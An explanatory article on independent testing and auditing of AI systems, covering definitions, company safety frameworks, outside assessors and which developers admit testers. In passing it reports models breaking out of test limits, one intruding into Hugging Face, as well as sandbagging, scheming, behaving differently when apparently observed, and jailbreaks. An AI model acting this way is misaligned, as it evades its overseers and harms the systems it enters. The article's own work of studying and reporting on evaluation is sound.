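# Third-party testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems, and how companies take part

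## What is third-party testing and validation of an AI system?

In third-party testing, someone who neither built nor bought an AI system examines it. The examiner may measure how often the system makes mistakes, check whether the developer's statements about it are true, or judge whether it suits a customer's intended use. Government institutes, non-profit organisations, universities and commercial laboratories do this work. They examine systems ranging from the most capable general-purpose models to narrow tools that read X-rays or sort job applications.

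The practice is older than today's AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, started evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. It has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its page *SI measurement and evaluation* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI). The US government calls the whole activity TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The four words have different meanings, though people often treat them as synonyms. A buyer who confuses verification with validation can end up with a system that passes its checks but fails in actual use.

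### What the words mean

NIST's *Outline* (2025), the only part of a planned standard that NIST had published by July 2026, uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term. Evaluating a system means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, it meets a set of criteria. Testing is one such method, a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures something. A tester might run a system on a fixed set of questions and count the expected answers, or send it many requests at once to see how it handles the load. Interviews with users can also form part of an evaluation, but they are not tests in this sense. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Verification means checking a system against the specification its builders worked to, and validation means checking it against its intended use, which requires knowledge of the user and the setting that verification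 does not.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms differently. It covers outside scrutiny of frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. It defines verification as confirming that a particular claim, commitment or property is true, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, and evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. Both are types of assessment, and neither is a subset of the other. The glossary has no entry for testing or validation, perhaps because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to validate it against.

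Anyone who reads a test report needs to know which meaning of "verified" it uses. NIST calls a system verified when it meets its requirements, but Brundage and colleagues call a claim verified when it is shown to be true, so a company could have a verified claim that its model gives wrong answers to a third of medical questions. In practice the meanings often overlap, since a supplier who promises that a product meets its specification has made a claim that an outsider can check.

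Different communities of testers add to the confusion. In *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024) identified four: the TEVV tradition of the measurement institutes, the makers of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks on which models compete), researchers who borrow methods from psychology, and the "evals" groups that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The last group usually uses "evals" to mean adversarial testing, which other machine-learning researchers would not guess from the word. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked NIST to settle the definitions. More than two years later, NIST was still inviting comment on what the four terms in TEVV mean when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing evaluations.

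An audit is broader than a test. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to show that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An audit produces assurance, which is justified confidence for people who did not do the checking.

A third party is neither the developer of a system (the first party) nor its customer (the second party). These terms come from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that products and organisations meet requirements, which covers factory inspection and laboratory accreditation as well as software. ISO (2020), the field's international vocabulary standard, added entries for the key terms independence, impartiality, verification and validation, which the 2004 edition lacked.

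### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that reads a patient's notes and writes a one-page summary for the doctor on the next shift. The vendor states that, on notes from general adult wards, fewer than 1 summary in 100 contains a serious error, meaning a wrong or missing fact that could change treatment. The specification also requires every summary to list the patient's allergies and current medicines. The hospital brings in an independent laboratory.

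The laboratory first tests the tool on 2,000 sets of notes from general adult wards elsewhere. Two clinicians compare every summary with the original notes and mark serious errors by a written rule. They find 10, a rate of 0.5%. Since 2,000 notes are only a sample, the laboratory calculates that the true rate very probably lies between about 0.2% and 0.9%. That whole range is below 1%, so the vendor's claim holds. All 2,000 summaries also list allergies and medicines, as the specification requires, so the tool passes verification.

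Validation needs different notes. This hospital mostly treats elderly patients who stay for weeks and pass through several departments, and it has decided beforehand that it can tolerate at most 1 serious error in 100 summaries. The laboratory draws 500 records from the hospital's own wards and repeats the procedure. This time 19 summaries contain serious errors, or 3.8%, and the tool fails. Nobody has altered it between the two tests. The explanation appears when the laboratory splits both samples by the length of the record:

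| Summaries with serious errors | Short records | Long records | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| General adult wards elsewhere | 5 of 1,900 (0.3%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| The hospital's own wards | 0 of 125 (0%) | 19 of 375 (5.1%) | 19 of 500 (3.8%) |

The tool handles long records badly everywhere. The vendor's figure was accurate for the population it described, where only 1 record in 20 was long, but at this hospital 3 in 4 are.

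Evaluation, in NIST's broad sense, includes all of this and can go further. The laboratory might watch a few handovers and discover that busy doctors read the summary instead of the notes, so nobody catches omissions. It might also count the serious errors in summaries that doctors write by hand, because a 3.8% error rate would be an improvement if the doctors' own rate is 6%. The hospital could then reject the tool, confine it to short-stay wards or revise its own requirement. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, similarly advises buyers to ask whether a vendor's benchmark results, however impressive, are evidence about the buyer's own intended use.

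Verification alone can be hard. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI summaries of patient data and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a rate of serious fabrications) below 1 per 100,000. The attorney general's office alleged that such figures were "likely inaccurate", and the company denied any wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces agreed to describe its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff know how far to rely on them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. A tester who finds no errors in *n* trials can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 at that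 confidence level, reviewers would have to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers have distinguished verification from validation for decades. IEEE (1986), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, approved its first standard on the subject, number 1012, in September of that year, and the US government adopted it for federal use. The original covered plans for checking software. IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August of that year, extending it to hardware and whole systems. In both editions, engineers determine whether a product conforms to its requirements and whether it satisfies its intended use and the needs of its users.

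After the Space Shuttle Challenger accident in January 1986, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reviewed NASA's safety procedures. According to a later account by GAO, the congressional auditor, the Council found in 1988 that the development of the flight software was well run but questioned the independence of the checks, because the same contractors developed, verified and validated the code. NASA set up a programme for independent verification and validation (IV&V) in 1993 as a result of recommendations from the Council and the presidential commission on the accident.

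Also in 1993, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* split independence into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers had no hand in the development and form their own view of the problem, preferably with their own tools. Managerial independence means they decide what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means someone outside the development programme controls their budget, so that nobody in the programme can divert the money. NASA's definition, which the Council quoted, required an organisation that is "neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software", which is a third party in today's sense.

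### Why AI is harder to check

The engineers who checked shuttle software could compare it with written requirements, but nobody can write a complete specification of a good summary, let alone of a good answer to any question someone might ask. NIST accepts that some objectives are hard to turn into testable criteria, and that formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, is generally infeasible for large models.

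Many AI systems can also produce different outputs from the same input, such as two different summaries of the same notes, so one good result proves little and a tester has to report tendencies and likelihoods. Engineers usually handle complicated software by testing the parts separately and then checking how they work together. This works less well with AI because a model's behaviour is hard to predict and can disrupt the software built on it. NIST also observes that developers understand the model but seldom see how customers use it, while users know the setting but lack the developers' technical insight.

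An AI system can also change after release. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this configuration drift. Even if the underlying model stays the same, a company can rewrite its standing instructions, relax a filter, connect a new source of information or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these can alter the risk. A finding may become misleading within days or weeks. If the vendor in the hospital example switched to a cheaper model in March, the laboratory's January results would be about an earlier version of the product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

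### Models, systems and companies

A test report should also state exactly what was tested. A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the model's instructions, filters, data sources, connected tools and user interface. The hospital's summariser is a system, quite possibly built on another company's model, and a high score for the model would not have revealed the trouble with long records. Testing a model alone can understate or overstate the system's risk. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside software that chains many of its actions together, and strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

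An audit of a company also covers unreleased models, computing hardware, security, and how managers decide that a product is ready. Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier developers need this level of scrutiny because an accurate finding about one part can give a false picture of the whole company. An auditor might give the flagship product a clean report without ever seeing an internal research model that has wider permissions. Or the public service might be well defended while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues exclude firms that only build on someone else's model, such as the hospital's vendor, from their proposal, but they add that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

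### The case for outsiders, and its limit

Developers test their own systems and know them best, but they also profit from an early release and decide for themselves how much caution is enough. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outside tester has no launch date to meet, although one whose income depends on the developer may feel similar pressure.

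Outsiders also bring different methods. People who have worked on a product together tend to share assumptions about where it can fail, and the National Research Council considered a fresh viewpoint critical for catching subtle errors that the developers' own tests miss. US Air Force officials told the Council that independent teams had found defects that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that having a capable team present made developers more careful. These are the impressions of officials who used such teams, not results from a controlled comparison. For AI, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. An evaluator who works with several companies can also compare them and pass good practices between them, which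 is hard for a developer that sees only its own unreleased models.

Outsiders, however, know less than staff. They may not know which models exist, how the company trained them or what already worries the engineers. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements "lack the credibility" of statements free of conflicts of interest, but that third parties often lack the access they need to assess risk. The Air Force also found that the further a checking team sat from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. But the Council regarded "embedded" teams, which belong to the contractor and answer to the same managers as the developers, as barely independent, because they face peer pressure and may unconsciously approve the group's mistakes.

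An outsider with more access can close more of the gap. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and observe outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, the raw scores behind its choice of words, or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, architecture and training data. A laboratory with black-box access could count the summariser's errors on long records. With the logs, it might discover that the software cuts off each record after a certain number of pages, a fault the vendor could fix quickly. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, a four-step scale of confidence in an audit, rise partly with the tester's access. White-box access also requires the strongest protection for trade secrets. When Brundage and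 colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only black-box access.

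## How do AI companies test their own systems, and where do outsiders come in?

The company that builds a frontier model does most of the testing. Outside evaluators usually join by invitation, after the company has decided which dangers to look for and how to look for them, so what they can find depends heavily on the company's procedure.

### The safety framework

Frontier developers organise their tests around a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company will look for and how it will respond. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm and needs stronger protection. Only seven said they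 intended to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, although a threshold is of little use if the test underestimates the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, for example, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also listed less understood risks, such as sandbagging (underperforming on purpose in a test), for which it was still developing tests. In August 2026 the company announced a rewrite of the framework, but it still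 used the same three areas and two levels in its November test results.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions of Anthropic's policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Outside testers could previously check whether a model had reached a given capability level and whether the matching safeguard existed, but now they mostly have to judge whether Anthropic's argument about the risk is sound.

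Some thresholds are also hard to measure. For example, a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year multiplies the combined effect of computing power and better methods by 9, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Testing a single model can't show whether progress has doubled in this way, because staff have to estimate how fast it would have been without AI's help.

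### From training to release

Testing starts while a model is still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Training runs without an internet connection, monitoring software halts the work if a model gets online anyway, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

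Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's three methods. Staff run fixed tests for known risks, monitor what the model does in training and in use, and carry out adversarial audits, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour.

Evidence that a model may have reached a risk threshold can change a company's schedule. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Partly for that reason, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right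 tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and it needed stronger safeguards before release.

Companies test safeguards separately from capabilities. To find out what a model can do, testers often use a version with weakened restrictions. To find out whether the safeguards work, they attack the product as customers will receive it, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic wants its own attackers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together. (A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws.)

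Senior managers at both companies decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for stronger safeguards or call for a delay, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as AiNews reported. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and write the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

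They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust normally receive the risk report without having to approve it, but their approval is required when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

Companies publish their findings in two kinds of document. The first is a system card, which comes out with a new model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the training data, how OpenAI's own staff use the models, the results in each of the three risk areas, the safeguards, and ways someone might cause harm. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models together and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain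 kinds. Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a risk report to obey the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading. It acknowledges each cut. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

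### Where outsiders can enter

An outsider can take part at any of these stages if the company agrees. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved before it was finished) as well as the final release candidates, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The assessors it worked with included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes.

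In September 2026 OpenAI offered to admit assessors earlier in development and wanted them to examine its safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and it includes the evidence, the assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. But much of this material was still unfinished. Six days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered only initial guidelines for writing them.

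Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for comments before its executives approve a risk report. It also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. It must get a full external review of a risk report, and publish the findings, if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and so much has been cut from the report that readers cannot judge the company's conclusions. The Trust can also require a full review, a power it gained in April 2026 according to Anthropic's (2026) change log, but the company may keep that review private. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report among the first audits to reach their lowest assurance level.

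The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives three purposes for outside assessment. The first is to confirm the company's own results. For example, a company might ask a model about laboratory procedures to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, because experts think laboratory work is the hardest part. An outside biologist can check whether the questions test practical laboratory knowledge or only general knowledge of microbiology. The second purpose is to see whether a different method leads to the same conclusion. METR, for instance, uses its own set of tasks to measure how well a model can do AI research unaided. The third is to add expertise that the company lacks. Professional hackers, for example, can judge whether a model's skills would matter in a real attack.

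The Forum says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, because a company's own teams know its systems best. The argument is reasonable, though the Forum's members have an interest in keeping decisions in-house. Brundage and colleagues do not propose abolishing internal testing either. The two sides disagree more about who decides what to test and how. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, while the Forum suggests that confirming the company's results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But the evidence that a model is far from a threshold often comes from the company's own tests. If those tests miss a danger, a reviewer who uses the same method may miss it too.

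### A typical engagement, step by step

The company first chooses a tester from a small pool of candidates. The Forum expects candidates to show that they can protect secrets before they receive access. Anthropic requires reviewers of its risk reports to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on AI companies for their success. The Trust has to approve the reviewers.

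The two sides then agree on a contract. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually write a new contract for each engagement and keep it confidential, so readers of the results seldom know what the tester promised not to reveal. OpenAI has published some information about its confidentiality and publication terms. Anthropic forbids its reviewers to disclose confidential details, such as a model's design, size or cost, but otherwise lets them publish what they want, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

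Outsiders and the company partly negotiate the scope, but the company controls access and can leave out a risk or a system it would rather not discuss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out procedures for agreeing the scope and settling disputes when four organisations began a pilot inside the company in November 2026. Anthropic shows every section of a risk report to at least one outside reviewer, but it may divide the sections among several reviewers, so perhaps no outsider reads the whole argument.

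The company also supplies the model. An early checkpoint gives the tester more time but may lack abilities that later training adds. For some cybersecurity tests, OpenAI provides versions with lowered safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The results show what the model can do, which may be far more than a customer could get it to do. If a company supplies only the finished product, the tester may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

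Reviewers usually have little time, and the release date often sets their deadline. Anthropic asks for comments on a risk report within 30 days. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, by which point the chief executive has normally approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. Until it does, a formal review can correct the public record and influence later decisions, but it will often come too late to affect the decision in the report.

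The company usually sees a draft before publication. Under OpenAI's principles, developers get time to fix what the assessors have found and may ask for cuts to the draft. A delay is justified if the draft describes a jailbreak that still works. But seeing the draft also lets the company press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

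The results may then appear in the tester's own report, in the company's system card, or in both. The company chooses what goes into its system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings "where possible and relevant". Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out details of the method and sometimes do not name the evaluators, which makes it hard for readers to question them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends fuller disclosure, including the exact system tested, the tools it had, how much effort went into drawing out its abilities, and the checks on the results. Anthropic asks the reviewers of its risk reports to publish their own findings and to judge whether the company's cuts to the reports were reasonable.

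### What a test before release can miss

Most engagements end there. Brundage and colleagues write that companies often update their systems without giving testers a chance to reassess them. They call the mistake of judging a whole company by one part an "abstraction error" and describe four kinds.

*Portfolio blindness* means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even a perfect test of the models OpenAI was then selling would have missed this danger.

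*Configuration drift* is the gap between the tested product and the one in use, and it can exist from the first day. For example, a company might let a tester examine a trial version of its chatbot with a strict filter while some customers already use a version with a looser filter.

The third error is to assume that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test settings, the controls and the models' growing abilities. The same controls might well have contained a weaker model, so testing the model and the controls separately could have missed the problem. The incidents also show that outside testing carries risks.

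*Boundary mismatch* is the security error of checking the defences of the public product but not those of the research systems behind it. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen. Testers who attack only the chatbot would not measure that risk.

Companies have begun to check internal models and training runs as well as the models they are about to release. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes about 20% extra computing. The monitoring software examines every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

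Both measures still depend on the company. Anthropic's 30 days, for example, start only when Anthropic decides the model is riskier. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to monitor companies too, through automated checks of fast-changing products, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and a periodic examination of how the company makes decisions. Auditors would need continued access after the release to do this.

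## Who does the outside testing, and which companies take part?

Few outside organisations test frontier models, and even fewer could keep checking one company for years. In mid-2026, only four of nine leading developers named an outside tester of their flagship model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Testers also differ in what they know and how they access models, so a company that works with only one kind of tester can still have large gaps in its testing.

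### Government institutes

Government testers can draw on secret state knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, and its research leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testers who know how a safeguard works can target its weak points. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had shown the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, its unpublished policy on biological content, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor other models.

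The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which lets it run large tests. In July 2026 it placed AI agents from OpenAI and another developer in simulated computer networks and told them to break into three connected environments. The test produced some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in August. Agents went beyond the permitted targets in 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

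The US counterpart is CAISSI, which the government recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to a NIST statement quoted in Machine Herald (2026). It also tests foreign models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The public learns little of what the American centre finds. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope the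 connection will bring the centre more money. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that both the American and British governments prefer not to share the full results of certain tests.

### Specialist groups and commercial firms

A small research group can spend years on one kind of danger. METR measures how much a model can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio tests whether models have knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

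Transluce, another non-profit, studies how models behave and how to test them. In August 2026 its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Evaluators who want to know how a model treats ordinary customers therefore have to consider whether signs of their own identity change its answers.

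Commercial firms sell similar expertise. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Gray Swan, a security company, searched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Some firms also build tests that governments can use. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the American centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

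Consultancies such as Deloitte can help a company plan and carry out its tests. Certification bodies instead check an organisation against a published standard and issue a certificate. They work mainly on business uses of AI, and none is among the testers that frontier developers named to the Future of Life Institute.

Some outside testing requires a physical laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The comparison group had only the internet. A trial like this measures what people can do with a model's help, which a written test of the model cannot measure. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the trial.

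### Academics and bounty hunters

Academics can study questions that no company would pay them to ask, such as whether companies keep their promises. They can also use public documents to compare many firms without anyone's permission. Some academics also work inside companies. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies.

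Members of the public take part through bug bounties. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer a set of five biological questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Google's AI programme pays up to $20,000 and covers some kinds of misbehaviour by its products. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but not model behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. A bounty can attract many more attackers than a company could hire, but nobody knows how hard the unsuccessful ones tried, so a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that a model is safe.

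### When two rivals tested each other

A rival developer has an advantage over all these testers because it already has tests built for models of similar strength. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models for the tests.

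OpenAI (2025) reported results in four areas. The first was whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the user tried to extract a secret password from the instructions. o3 and both Claude models never revealed it. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when the user pressed the model over several turns to break a rule.

The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, but in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI accounted for errors by the grading software.

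In the third set of tests, the models faced difficult factual questions and could not look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. Which behaviour is better depends on the user. A doctor may prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone collecting ideas for a quiz may not mind checking a few answers.

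In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering, so reasoning did not reliably make a model more honest.

Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model it tested, according to a summary of its *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests.

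The exchange does not support a precise ranking of the models, although VentureBeat presented it as a way for businesses to choose between them. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. In the test of conflicting instructions, for example, OpenAI tested Claude with attacks that people had written against OpenAI's models. Attackers who had studied Claude might have found different weaknesses.

The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI let each company see how its models performed on unfamiliar tests. Anthropic's tests included scenarios about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which OpenAI had not prioritised. But neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out on 27 August. Rivals may also be reluctant to share the secrets that a deeper examination would require.

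### Which companies let testers in

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a survey. Five of them replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Their answers and the documents give this picture of testing before release:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Strongest access reported |
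|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Unreleased version, with its full reasoning |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Model without harmlessness training or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2 to 3 weeks | Model with relevant filters switched off |
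| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Not stated | Model without harmlessness training or filters |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |
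| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |

More testers do not always mean more thorough testing. Meta named the most, with eight organisations, but four of them worked on biological risks, and their tasks included helping to plan experiments and interpret results. Anthropic named only one tester, which examined both hacking skills and alignment.

Several companies also use the same few testers. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a weakness in its methods could affect what all three believe about whether their models scheme.

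Google DeepMind pays its testers. OpenAI offers payment to all of its assessors, though some decline, and it reported no financial ties to METR or the two government institutes. Anthropic and Meta did not give details of payment. OpenAI's outside tests ended after many of its own staff had begun using the model. Meta's ended before many of its staff had begun using its model, so the findings could still affect internal use as well as release.

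The Future of Life Institute also looked for cases where a company had commissioned outsiders to confirm that its own tests for dangerous abilities were accurate and that it had interpreted the results correctly. It found no mention of this for any of the nine models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are similar, but a risk report covers the company's models together rather than a single model.

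A company's record of outside testing for one model is a poor guide to the next. In its previous round, in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but in the next round Meta named eight organisations. Google began naming its testers, although their longest period of access fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. xAI had reported unnamed testers with more than five weeks of access to Grok 4, but did not mention any in its documents for Grok 4.1. Anthropic went from two named testers to one.

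### What companies promised the White House

An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers more companies. It checked what 16 firms had done to meet the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. One commitment was to involve independent experts in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) before major releases.

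The research team turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence for a yes. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 53%.

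Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for outside red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon and Microsoft earned the point for internal red-teaming but not for outside red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the commitment, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

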